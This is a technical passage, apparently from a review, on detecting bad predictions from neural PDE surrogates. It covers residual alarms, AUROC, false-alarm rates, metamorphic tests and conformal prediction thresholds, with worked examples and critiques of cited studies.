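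2. Hold out whole regimes as well as random cases. Random test cases resemble the training data, and a surrogate can be brittle under a shift even when its ordinary test scores look excellent, as *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) points out. It helps to change one thing at a time. For example, Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, kept the equation and its parameters fixed and changed only the type of starting state.
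3. Record the residual and the true error of every case, using the code that will run in deployment. If the equation's coefficients vary between cases, put the residuals on a common scale first. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* does this by dividing each residual by that of the reference solution with the most similar coefficients.
4. Train the surrogate several times from different random seeds, which set its starting weights, and repeat the whole test each time.
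5. Test OOD detection separately from error detection. For error detection, a case is bad if its error exceeds the user's tolerance. For OOD detection, the label is whether the case comes from a withheld regime, whatever its error. Then measure error detection again inside the withheld regime alone, since that is where the alarm has to work after a shift.

### Rank correlation, AUROC and false-alarm rate

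Five made-up cases are enough to define the usual measures. Suppose the user can tolerate errors of up to 4%, so cases D and E are bad.

| Case | Error | Rank by error | Residual | Rank by residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 | 0.12 | 2 |
| B | 2% | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| C | 3% | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| D | 5% | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| E | 20% | 5 | 0.60 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings and ignores the sizes of the numbers. The formula in *GFocal* (2025) divides the covariance of the two sets of ranks by the product of their standard deviations. If there are no ties, this equals 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of cases and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 0.8.

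AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher residual than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. In the example, the bad case has the higher residual in five of the six pairs of a bad and a good case (the exception is D against C), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

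Neither measure involves a threshold, but an alarm needs one. With a threshold of 0.28, the alarm goes off for C and E. It catches one of the two bad cases, a detection rate of 50%, and goes off for one of the three good cases, a false-alarm rate of 33%.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many cases with no fault. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, built an alarm to detect networks trained with the wrong coefficient. The residual in their problems has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, so the value that best fits a trained network is (A·B)/(B·B). The alarm goes off if this value is too far from the documented coefficient.

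For Burgers' equation, the alarm went off for 3 of 300 networks with the right coefficient, a false-alarm rate of 1% (95% interval about 0.3% to 2.9%). It caught every network whose coefficient was off by 2% or more, and 9 of 12 that were off by 1%. Because it only compares the network with its documentation, it would miss an error in the documented value itself.

### How many alarms are right

Even a good alarm can be wrong more often than right if bad predictions are rare. Suppose a surrogate makes 1,000 predictions and 50 are bad. The alarm catches 80% of the bad ones, or 40. It also goes off for 5% of the 950 good ones, or about 48. Of the roughly 88 alarms, 40 are right, or about 46%.

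The share depends heavily on how common bad predictions are. In the next table, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Bad predictions per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

The last row resembles many research test sets, in which half the cases are deliberately OOD. The same alarm may be right 94% of the time in such a test and less than half the time in ordinary use.

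When bad predictions are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms more than catching the last few errors does. With 50 bad predictions, catching all of them would raise that share from 46% to 51%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to 81%.

An alarm can still be useful when only 46% of the predictions it flags are bad. Of the roughly 912 predictions it doesn't flag, 10 are bad, so using only those reduces the share of bad predictions in use from 5% to 1.1%.

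### Results for wings and bluff bodies

Jabbary and Ghanavati trained three kinds of network on 800 simulated wing sections and tested them on 200 others. Transolver, a published network that uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, was the most accurate of those they compared on this task. The other two were a much weaker grid network, a Fourier neural operator, and MeshGraphNet, which passes information between neighbouring points of a mesh. Jabbary and Ghanavati also trained a grid network on slow, laminar flow around circles, squares and diamonds, and held out the largest bodies for testing.

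The table gives the rank correlation between each case's average residual and its error, with the standard deviation across seeds. "Corrector" means a second network that adjusts the first network's prediction.

| Network | Test cases | Seeds | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transolver | Wings, similar to training | 5 | 0.61 ± 0.05 |
| MeshGraphNet | Wings, similar to training | 3 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |
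| Grid network | Wings, similar to training | 3 | 0.40 ± 0.003 |
| Grid network with corrector | Wings, similar to training | 3 | 0.83 ± 0.002 |
| Grid network | Wings, unseen Reynolds numbers | 3 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
| Grid network with corrector | Wings, unseen Reynolds numbers | 3 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |
| Grid network | Wings, unseen wind angles | 3 | 0.31 ± 0.06 |
| Grid network with corrector | Wings, unseen wind angles | 3 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
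| Grid network | Laminar flow, larger bodies | 3 | 0.77 ± 0.12 |

All the correlations were positive, so the residual carried some information about the error in every setting. A residual with a correlation of 0.61 ranks many cases in the wrong order of error, but it can still be good enough to find the worst ones. For the averaged predictions of five Transolver networks, which had nearly the same correlation, the residual separated the worst tenth of cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.87.

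The laminar result may be stronger than Transolver's because the monitored equation is more accurate for laminar flow. This flow has no eddy viscosity, so the monitor doesn't depend on a turbulence model or on the network's prediction of eddy viscosity.

The plain grid network's mean squared error in the main velocity component was 3.5 on familiar cases, 16.2 at unseen Reynolds numbers and 4.3 at unseen wind angles. The correlation was high at the unseen Reynolds numbers but fell to 0.31 at the unseen wind angles. Perhaps the errors at the new Reynolds numbers varied widely, which made them easy to rank, but Jabbary and Ghanavati don't report the spread. Either way, a high correlation under one shift is weak evidence that the correlation will be high under another.

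With the corrector, the correlation at unseen angles was at least 0.72 for every seed, compared with at most 0.38 without it. On familiar wings, the corrector doubled the correlation but made some predictions worse, increasing the squared error by 129% for the cross-stream velocity and 57% for pressure. Jabbary and Ghanavati ran these shift tests only on the weak grid network, so it is unclear how Transolver's residual would behave at unseen angles.

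### Tests on other problems

None of the independent studies repeats the wing tests, but several measure something close.

The most favourable evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who divided the error by the size of the residual for 500 test cases of each problem. For a stretched rubber-like solid, this ratio always lay between 0.43 and 1.20, so the residual gave the error to within a factor of about three. The reference solution's residual was negligible for this problem, at about 1% of the mean squared residual.

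In their diffusion problem with a reaction term, the residual floor made up 69% of the mean squared residual. After they subtracted each case's floor, which a monitor can't do at run time, the ratio ranged from 0.54 to 2.98. The conditions were also nearly ideal, because the researchers chose the form of the equations so that the residual would match the error, and built the network's outputs to suit that form.

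A check that needs no equation gave more mixed results. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks that can jump forward by different lengths of time. One jump of 64 steps should give the same state as two jumps of 32, so the difference between the two predictions is a residual. They tested how well this residual picked out the worst quarter of cases in 54 settings (three physical systems, six jump lengths and three degrees of shift).

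The median AUROC was 0.76. For a gas flow with shocks, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 and was often highest far from the training data, where failures were severe and easy to separate. For a chemical reaction, the network was almost equally accurate on every case, and the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.77.

The check failed for a bouncing ball in one setting far from the training data, where the AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance. Repeating the training with three seeds gave 0.43. The network's errors there came mainly from predicting the wrong number of wall collisions, and the difference between one long jump and two short ones no longer reflected these errors.

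Work on choosing training data indirectly supports the idea that the residual tracks error. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* reports that adding the cases with the largest residuals reduced the error faster than adding random cases, on average over five seeds. This suggests that high residuals mark cases where the surrogate can still improve. But a clustering method that ignores the physics did about equally well, so the result is weak evidence that the residual would work as an alarm.

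### Monitoring a quantity that training reduced

Many surrogates are trained with a physics loss, a term that penalises the equation's residual. This training may make the residual a weaker signal at run time. When Jabbary and Ghanavati trained the grid network without its physics loss, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.61, and it rose for all three seeds.

One plausible explanation is that training removes mainly the errors that strongly affect the residual. In the earlier example with two unknowns, training with a penalty on the residual greatly reduces errors in x₁ but hardly reduces errors in x₂, which the residual scales down by 1,000. The remaining errors are mostly in x₂, and the residual is a poor measure of their size.

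The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because removing the physics loss also changed the model's errors. The squared error in the main velocity component fell from 3.5 to 2.0, while that in surface pressure doubled. Lauer and colleagues' results with soft checksums provide some support for the effect, since penalising disagreement during training made their check miss more unfamiliar cases.

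The danger is clearest when the monitored residual leaves out part of the problem. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, studied equations using networks that output both a quantity and its slope. The slope was the exact derivative of the quantity in one version of each network, while training only lightly penalised a mismatch between them in the other. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, the second version had the lower equation residual even though its two outputs disagreed by more than the tolerance.

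Musah compares different networks, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a residual ranks one network's predictions. "Worse" here also means that the outputs violate the relation between them, not that their measured error is larger. The remedy is to include that relation in the monitor.

A residual can still help detect errors after a network has been trained on it. Qiu and colleagues trained their network entirely on the residual that they later compared with the error, and it still tracked the error closely in the solid. Their residual is large whenever the error is large, at least near the solution, so training can't reduce it much below its floor while leaving a large error. Jabbary and Ghanavati's residual lacks this property, because it is zero for a uniform flow even when the error is large.

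Even for a well-chosen residual, the training method changes how much error a given value indicates. For the reaction problem, Qiu and colleagues trained the same network a second time, directly on the error. The two versions were almost equally accurate, with mean errors of 0.84% and 0.83%, but the second version's mean squared residual was 2.5 times as large. A threshold set for one version would be wrong for the other. It is therefore worth repeating the whole test after any change to the training loss and keeping at least one check that is not used in training.

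### Finding the bad region within a prediction

A map of the residual is a much less reliable guide to error than the residual's average over the whole case, as the earlier rank correlation of 0.22 across cells suggests. That figure is for Transolver with the corrector, which had a linear correlation of 0.60. Linear correlation gives more weight to extreme values, so the difference suggests that a few cells with very large residuals also had large errors, while ranking the remaining cells by residual gave an order close to random with respect to error.

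Averaging over patches of 16 by 16 cells raised the rank correlation in 93% of cases and nearly doubled it for the averaged predictions of several networks. Smoothing the map instead gave a similar gain. The patches divide the grid into 64 squares, and the residual identified the worst tenth of these with an AUROC of about 0.7. A user could reasonably treat the map as a hint about which part of the flow to inspect, but not which individual cells.

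The earlier cylinder test shows why such maps need a control. The bright ring around the cylinder isn't a sign that the prediction failed there, because the contrast was even stronger for wing sections that the network predicted to within about 0.6%. The residual near the wing was about 23 times the residual far away, compared with about 18 times for the cylinder.

The sevenfold difference far from the body is better evidence, because stencils that reach into the solid don't affect the residual there. But the test used only one unfamiliar shape, which had no reference solution, and the comparison wings were all familiar and well predicted, so it can't show whether the residual responds to unfamiliar shapes or to bad predictions. Separating the two would require unfamiliar shapes that the network predicts well, or familiar ones that it predicts badly.

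### Traps in the test

A wide spread of errors inflates the correlation. Suppose the residual is the error multiplied by a random factor, usually between 0.6 and 1.6, and both the error and the factor are log-normally distributed. If most errors lie within a factor of 1.3 of the median, the rank correlation is about 0.43. If most lie within a factor of 4.5, it is about 0.94, although the residual is just as informative about each error. Jabbary and Ghanavati suggest that this partly explains MeshGraphNet's correlation of 0.85. Plotting residual against error and reporting the range of errors next to the correlation reveals the problem.

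Pooling different groups of cases has a similar effect. If 100 familiar cases have small errors and small residuals, and 100 unfamiliar ones have large errors and large residuals, the rank correlation between residual and error over all 200 is 0.75, even when the order within each group is random. An alarm based on this residual could tell the two groups apart but couldn't pick out the worse predictions within either.

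Raw residuals from problems with different coefficients also shouldn't be ranked together. McShannon and Dietrich trained networks on the flow in a box with a sliding lid, some with the correct viscosity and some with a viscosity that was a third too low. After 25,000 training steps, the networks with the wrong viscosity had the lower loss (0.0063 against 0.0075), partly because a lower viscosity shrinks one term in the residual.

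A threshold tuned on the test cases will look better than it is. If the test set contains ten bad cases, a threshold just below the lowest of their residuals catches all ten by construction, but it will probably catch a smaller share of new bad cases. Lakshmanan and Chopra avoided this problem by setting their threshold on separate validation cases.

Results from too few seeds can mislead even when there are plenty of test cases. In the laminar test, the three seeds gave correlations of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.93. Resampling the test cases for the last seed gave a 95% interval of 0.91 to 0.95, which excludes the other two results. The interval reflects only the choice of test cases, not the variation between training runs. Jabbary and Ghanavati also retracted an earlier result from a single seed, in which the corrector appeared to improve the ranking of wings by lift. The improvement disappeared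 across three seeds.

Successive moments of one simulation are not independent cases either. Li and colleagues found that a surrogate failed one check on all ten frames they tested. If the frames were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be 69% to 100%. Because they were successive frames from a single simulation, the failure rate is even less certain than that interval suggests.

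### Metamorphic tests

Reference solutions are often too slow to compute in large numbers. Metamorphic tests mostly don't need them, because they rerun the surrogate on a changed input and check whether its prediction changes as it should. For example, if a wave travels round a loop, shifting the starting wave by a quarter of the loop should shift the prediction by the same amount. Any difference between the original prediction, shifted by a quarter of the loop, and the prediction for the shifted input is an inconsistency in the surrogate.

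The relation has to be true for the case in question. The shift test works on a loop but not between two fixed walls, because moving the wave changes its distance from each wall. Running a flow backwards in time is no use as a test if the fluid is viscous, since friction isn't reversible. Li and colleagues accept a relation only if it meets four conditions:

- It has a basis in the physics or in the design of the software.
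- The change to the input meets the requirements of that relation, such as a symmetric channel for a mirror test.
- The boundaries keep their meaning, and it is clear how the two outputs should correspond.
- The tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the check itself.

The last condition ruled out an absolute test of mass conservation for their cylinder flow, because even the reference solution had a noticeable mass imbalance on that coarse mesh. They instead compared the surrogate's imbalance with the reference solution's, and the two differed by less than 1%. This comparison, however, needs a reference solution.

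Their mirror test illustrates how to tell a faulty surrogate from a badly chosen relation. On the original mesh, the cylinder sat 7.2 millimetres off centre, and some mirrored mesh points landed about one cell edge away from the nearest real point. Even an exact solver would have failed an exact mirror test on that mesh. The surrogate's mismatch was about four times the error from matching the points, but the geometry could have caused some of the mismatch.

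The surrogate failed on exactly symmetric meshes in all 18 runs, across six trained versions and three inputs. In the first of these runs, the mismatch was slightly larger than the flow, so the asymmetric mesh couldn't fully explain it. These meshes contained no cylinder and were unlike the training data, so the failure is better evidence of how the network generalises than of its accuracy on ordinary cases.

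Passing a test is not always evidence that a model is accurate. The surrogate gave exactly the same answer when Li and colleagues renumbered the mesh points, but its architecture guarantees that result even if its predictions are wrong. The test can still catch a bug in the code that prepares the mesh.

If two answers violate a relation that applies to them, and the mismatch exceeds the tolerance, at least one of them is wrong. The violation doesn't show which one is wrong or by how much. Before using the size of the mismatch as a run-time alarm, an engineer would have to compare it with the true error case by case, as for any other residual. The alarm would also require running the surrogate twice for every query.

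## Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

A residual that ranks predictions well still needs a threshold before it can serve as an alarm. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out cases so that new cases from the same source exceed it at a chosen rate. An engineer who picked the threshold by eye from a plot of test cases would not know this rate. The method works with any score, including the true error, which gives a band around the answer. It can also be applied to the residual alone, which needs no reference solutions but shows only how unusual a residual is.

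### The 91st smallest of 100 scores

Suppose the engineer accepts a miss rate of 10%, meaning that at most 10% of new cases should exceed the threshold.

1. Set aside 100 cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score that is higher for worse cases.
3. Sort the scores and use the 91st smallest as the threshold.

The general rule is to take the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here n is 100 and α is 0.1, so the position is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91.

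The n + 1 counts the new case's score along with the 100 old ones, making 101. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 (ignoring ties). It stays within the threshold if it ranks among the lowest 91, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest old score as the threshold would give 90/101, or 89.1%, just below the 90% target.

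The correction matters more for small calibration sets. With eight calibration cases, the threshold for 90% coverage would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold can guarantee that coverage. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires at least 9 cases, and 1% requires at least 99.

The argument assumes that the 101 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but successive frames from one simulation don't. The condition also fails when the calibration cases are early steps of a forecast and the new case is a later step, so forecasts need a threshold that varies with time.

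A design search also breaks exchangeability, though less obviously. The search picks shapes for which the surrogate predicts low drag, and some of them look good only because the surrogate underestimates their drag. A calibration set of randomly chosen shapes doesn't represent shapes selected this way.

### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new calibration cases. In practice there is only one calibration set, and its threshold may be a little too high or too low. With 100 calibration cases, the coverage (the share of new cases within the threshold) will usually be between 84% and 95%. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, or about 1 point with 1,000 cases.

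Experiments agree with the theory on average coverage. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), bands for the drag of cars had a mean coverage of 90.1% over repeated resampling, against a target of 90%. But *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that certification in fields such as aerospace takes more than a global error figure. An engineer in such a field has to defend the one threshold in use.

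The guarantee also averages over easy and hard inputs. If 80% of inputs are easy and have 97.5% coverage, the other 20% can have only 60% coverage and overall coverage will still be 90%. An engineer who cares about the hard group should calibrate it separately.

### Calibrating the true error

To get a band around the prediction, the engineer uses the true error, |y − ŷ|, as the score, where y is the reference solution and ŷ is the prediction. If the 91st smallest error in lift is 0.02, the band for a new wing is the predicted lift ± 0.02.

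Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, used 200 calibration cases for a surrogate of steady heat conduction and obtained 89.1% coverage for a target of 90%. Chin attributes the shortfall to a 1/(n + 1) allowance in the guarantee, but the guarantee has no such allowance. Coverage ordinarily varies by about 2 percentage points between calibration sets of 200 cases, which is enough to explain the shortfall.

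For whole fields, Chin pools the errors at all grid points into one list, an approach that *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) finds in several recent studies. On a 32 by 32 grid, 200 cases give 204,800 errors, but neighbouring errors are so similar that they carry much less information than 204,800 independent errors would. Pooling gives roughly 90% coverage averaged over the grid, not 90% at each point as Chin states. The band could contain the true temperature nearly everywhere and miss it mostly beside a heat source, where the temperature is highest.

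A simpler way to cover all 1,024 points at once is to give each case a single score, such as its largest error at any point. Chin's alternative divides the 10% among the points, which would need at least 10,239 calibration cases.

A fixed-width band is too wide where the surrogate is usually accurate. As *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) explains, the guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score determines how wide the band is. Dividing each error by an estimate of the local uncertainty lets the width vary. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the residual R for this, with the score

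|y − ŷ| / (1 + λ|R|)

where λ sets how much the residual counts. If q is the threshold, the band is ŷ ± q(1 + λ|R|). With q = 0.02 and λ = 2, the band is ± 0.024 for a residual of 0.1 and ± 0.06 for a residual of 1. If the residual turns out to be unrelated to the error, the average coverage is still 90% and the band is merely wider than necessary.

Jabbary and Ghanavati divide the error by the disagreement among several predictions. For pressure, five separately trained Transolver networks gave a threshold of 2.35. Jabbary and Ghanavati also tried dropout, which produces several predictions from one network by randomly switching parts of it off. These predictions were almost identical, so the threshold came to about 1.6 billion and the band had nearly the same width everywhere. Coverage was about 90% both times, so good coverage is weak evidence that the band's width is informative.

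Conformal bands can have good coverage even when the surrogate is inaccurate. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026), two neural operators underestimated an electrical impedance by 98%. Their conformal bands still contained the true value in all 12 tests for one operator and 10 of 12 for the other, because the bands were 1.8 to 3.6 times as wide as the impedance.

### Calibrating the residual alone

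Gopakumar and colleagues use the size of the residual, |D(ŷ)|, as the score, where D is the monitored equation. Calibration then needs only inputs, because a correct answer should leave a residual of zero:

1. Draw inputs from the range that the surrogate will meet in use.
2. Run the surrogate on them and compute the residuals.
3. Take the corrected quantile q, as before.
4. Accept a new prediction if its residual is at most q, and otherwise reject it.

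They prove that if the residuals are exchangeable, a new one is within q with a probability of at least 1 − α. (The printed proof divides by n where it should divide by n + 1, but the result stands.)

The rule accepts about 90% of ordinary predictions and rejects about 10% whether the surrogate is excellent or poor, because a poor surrogate's large residuals raise q. The size of q is therefore a better indicator of the surrogate's quality than the 90% coverage is.

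The pass rate doesn't depend on whether the residual represents the physics correctly. A monitor that omitted a term of the equation would still accept 90% of predictions, and so would one that used a random number instead of the residual. Gopakumar and colleagues found that coverage held on both coarse and fine grids, but this isn't evidence that the coarse-grid residual is accurate, because discretisation error affects the width of the limits rather than the coverage.

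Whether a limit applies to each cell or to the whole prediction matters when deciding which predictions to reject. With 90% limits for each cell, about 10% of the cells in a typical prediction exceed their limits, so a rule that rejects any prediction containing such a cell would reject nearly all of them.

The whole-prediction version avoids this by giving each case a single score. It divides the residual in each cell by the standard deviation of that cell's calibration residuals and takes the largest ratio as the score. Suppose the standard deviations in two cells are 0.1 and 1, and a new prediction leaves residuals of 0.4 and 2. The ratios are 4 and 2, so the score is 4. With a threshold of 3.5, the rule rejects the prediction because 0.4 is unusually large for the first cell, even though the second cell has the larger residual. Strictly, the standard deviations should come from cases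 outside the calibration set, because each calibration case affects the standard deviations used to scale its own score, and a new case doesn't.

Checking more than one equation can increase false alarms. If the limits for mass and momentum each reject up to 10% of ordinary cases, rejecting predictions that exceed either limit can reject up to 20%. Setting each limit to reject at most 5% keeps the total at or below 10%. Rejecting only predictions that exceed both limits causes fewer false alarms but misses errors that affect only one equation.

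Gopakumar and colleagues applied the method to two surrogates for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion. One predicts how blobs of plasma move outwards and hit the wall, about a million times faster than the solver. They monitored the residual of the temperature equation because that equation contains all the predicted variables, and a map of the residual resembled that of the true error. The other surrogate predicts the magnetic field that balances the plasma's pressure for a given arrangement of coils, about 10,000 times faster than a solver. Its limit is meant to discard predicted fields that violate this balance. The evidence for both surrogates is mainly example maps, so it is unclear what share of bad predictions the limits would catch.

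### Why coverage stayed at 95% after a shift

Gopakumar and colleagues also tested three surrogates on starting states from outside the training range, with a coverage target of 95%.

| Problem | Error, familiar inputs | Error, shifted inputs | Increase | Coverage of residual, familiar | Coverage of residual, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.0000178 | 0.00246 | 138 times | 95.5% | 95.4% |
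| Fluid flow | 0.000107 | 0.00370 | 35 times | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Magnetised plasma | 0.00220 | 0.0471 | 21 times | 95.5% | 95.7% |

The errors became much larger, but the share of residuals within their limits hardly changed. An alarm based on these limits would go off about 5% of the time on both kinds of input, so it wouldn't detect the shift.

The likely explanation is that the limits for the shifted tests came from shifted inputs. Gopakumar and colleagues don't state this outright for these tests, but they write that validation uses the same range of conditions as calibration, and their appendices repeat this for the individual problems. Their results for bands based on the true error also support it. Those bands have a fixed width in each cell, and they covered 95.6% of the shifted wave cases. Bands fitted to the much smaller errors on familiar inputs would be very unlikely to cover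 that many.

A limit calibrated on shifted inputs adapts to the shift instead of detecting it. Suppose 95% of the residuals on familiar inputs are below 0.2, while those on shifted inputs are mostly around 2. With the limit at 0.2, nearly every prediction on shifted inputs sets off the alarm. If an engineer recalibrates on the shifted inputs, the limit might rise to 4, and 95% of those predictions would pass.

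To detect a shift, the engineer should therefore keep the limit calibrated on familiar inputs. Recalibrating on the new inputs is still useful for measuring how much the violation has grown, because it needs no solver runs. If the limit rises from 0.2 to 4, the predictions violate the equation about 20 times as much as before.

### A limit on the residual is not a limit on the error

The coverage guarantee applies to the residual, not to physical variables such as temperature or velocity, and Gopakumar and colleagues list this as the method's first limitation. Deriving bounds on the physical variables would mean finding all the fields whose residuals are within the limit, which they expect to require approximations or computationally intensive sampling. They are less careful in their summary for general readers, where they write that the method "successfully identifies which predictions are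 trustworthy with statistical guarantees". The guarantee covers only how often residuals stay within the limit.

*A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that residuals alone don't give statistically meaningful bounds on the true error. For example, the earlier wave that was half a radian out of phase would pass any limit on the residual.

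If a stability constant exists and the residual floor is zero, multiplying the limit on the residual by the constant gives a limit on the error. In the example with two unknowns, the constant is 1,000, so a residual limit of 0.002 would allow errors of up to 2, twice as large as the true values.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

After a distribution shift, a new case's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so coverage can fall to any level. For example, if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the coverage of a fixed 90% band falls to 59% when a shift doubles their spread and to 42% when it triples their spread. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* contrasts conformal coverage with a certified bound, which holds for each output separately.

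Loss of coverage is useful in a residual alarm because it makes a distribution shift detectable. If the spread of the residuals doubles and the limit stays fixed, the alarm rate rises from 10% to 41%. But if the shift increases the errors without changing the residuals, as with an unrecorded change in a material's conductivity, the error band loses coverage while the alarm rate stays at 10%.

Error bands sometimes remain valid after a distribution shift. Jabbary and Ghanavati fitted a grid network's error bands on familiar wings, with a target coverage of 90%, and then applied them unchanged to unseen regimes.

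| Output | Familiar wings | Unseen Reynolds numbers | Unseen wind angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main velocity component | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Cross-stream velocity | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| Pressure | 92% | 94% | 90% |

Jabbary and Ghanavati divided the errors by the dropout spread rather than the residual. On unfamiliar inputs, the spread grew along with the errors. If both double, their ratio stays the same, and so does the coverage. They present this stable coverage as an observation, not a guarantee, because the spread does not always have to grow enough. In Gopakumar and colleagues' flow test, for instance, the coverage of an uncalibrated ensemble band fell from 91% to 31%.

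### Refitting the band after a correction

A band fitted to a surrogate's raw predictions may be wrong for corrected predictions, because the correction changes the errors. Jabbary and Ghanavati measured this by correcting a grid network's predictions with a second network and keeping the original band width. They then refitted the band on corrected calibration cases.

| Output | Coverage before correction | After correction, old band width | After correction, refitted band |
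|---|---|---|---|
| Main velocity component | 85.6% | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| Cross-stream velocity | 89.6% | 81.9% | 89.4% |
| Pressure | 86.4% | 77.7% | 83.4% |

The correction reduced the errors in the main velocity component, so the old band became wider relative to those errors. The correction also increased the errors in the other two outputs, and their coverage fell by about 8 percentage points. Refitting the band restored most or all of the lost coverage. With only 15 calibration and 15 test cases, the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

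For the stronger Transolver network, the correction reduced the errors in pressure. The band set by the old threshold of 2.35 then covered about 93% of cases. Refitting lowered the threshold to 2.10, which narrowed the band by about 11% and left coverage near 91%. Keeping the old threshold would have been safe here, but the band would have been wider than necessary.

Filtering predictions through an alarm changes the distribution of errors among those that remain, so a band that covers 90% of all predictions may not cover 90% of the accepted ones. To get a band for accepted predictions, one can fix the alarm threshold first, apply it to a separate set of calibration cases, and fit the band only to the cases that pass.

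### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A miss rate of 10% is a convention. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with an unnecessary solver run triggered by a false alarm.

1. Set the largest acceptable error, and express the cost of a missed error in solver runs. If it wastes a wind-tunnel test that costs as much as 50 runs, the figure is 50.
2. Collect cases with reference solutions that resemble those expected in use, and record the residual and the error of each.
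3. For each candidate threshold, count the missed errors and needless runs. If the collection contains more bad cases than ordinary use would, scale the counts to match ordinary use.
4. Add up the costs and choose the threshold with the lowest total.
5. Check that the solver can handle the resulting number of alarms.
6. Measure both rates again on cases that played no part in choosing the threshold.

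Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are bad and the tests give the following counts. The last two columns are total costs in solver runs.

| Threshold | Missed errors | Needless runs | Total if a missed error costs 5 runs | Total if a missed error costs 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25 | 10 | 135 | 1,260 |
| High | 10 | 48 | 98 | 548 |
| Medium | 5 | 95 | 120 | 345 |
| Low | 2 | 190 | 200 | 290 |

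The high threshold is best if a missed error is as bad as 5 needless runs, but if it is as bad as 50, it is worth accepting 190 needless runs to catch all but two of the errors.

A low threshold can trigger more solver runs than there is capacity for. In Jabbary and Ghanavati's system, a prediction takes about 5.2 seconds from start to finish, including about a thousandth of a second for the residual check and error band. The solver that generated the training data takes about 25 minutes per case on 16 processor cores. A thousand predictions therefore take about 87 minutes, but an alarm rate of 10% adds 100 solver runs, which take about 42 hours. The whole job is then just under 10 times faster than running the solver on every case, compared with 286 times faster without alarms.

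Conformal prediction can also limit either kind of mistake. To limit needless runs, the engineer sets the threshold using only cases with acceptable errors. If there are 100 such cases and the threshold is their 91st smallest residual, the alarm goes off for at most 10% of good predictions on average.

To limit missed errors, the engineer calibrates only on bad cases. Suppose there are 50 and the alarm goes off for any residual at or above the fifth smallest. The alarm misses a new bad case only if its residual is among the five smallest of the 51, which has a probability of 9.8%. A 10% limit on missed errors requires at least nine bad cases. Both limits need reference solutions to sort good cases from bad, and both assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

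The two limits may conflict. For example, if keeping false alarms below 10% requires a threshold of at least 0.30, and keeping missed errors below 10% requires a threshold of at most 0.22, no threshold meets both limits. The engineer then has to find a better score, improve the surrogate, or accept more false alarms or more missed errors.

### Noticing when recalibration is due

Changes that always require recalibration include retraining the surrogate, adding or changing a correction step, moving to another mesh, and editing the residual's code or coefficients. Gradual changes are harder to notice, but keeping two running records helps.

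- **The alarm rate:** With a 10% limit from 100 calibration cases, the next 100 predictions should set off about 10 alarms. The standard deviation is about 4, because both the calibration set and the new cases vary by chance. Fifteen alarms are therefore unremarkable, while 25 are strong evidence of a change. An unusually low rate also deserves a look, since overly smooth predictions can have very small residuals.
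- **Random spot checks:** Running the solver on a random sample of all predictions, including those that pass, shows whether the error band still holds. With 90% coverage, about 5 of 50 checks should fall outside the band. If 15 do, the band is too narrow. These checks can reveal errors that leave no residual, provided the solver itself uses the right inputs and equation.

Comparing the distributions of recent inputs and calibration inputs is useful, but it can't replace the spot checks. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* gives a counterexample with models chained in stages. The inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and each stage should pass its input x on unchanged, but the first model returns 3 − x. Its outputs are also spread evenly between 1 and 2, so the next stage's inputs have exactly the expected distribution, yet the final coverage is zero.

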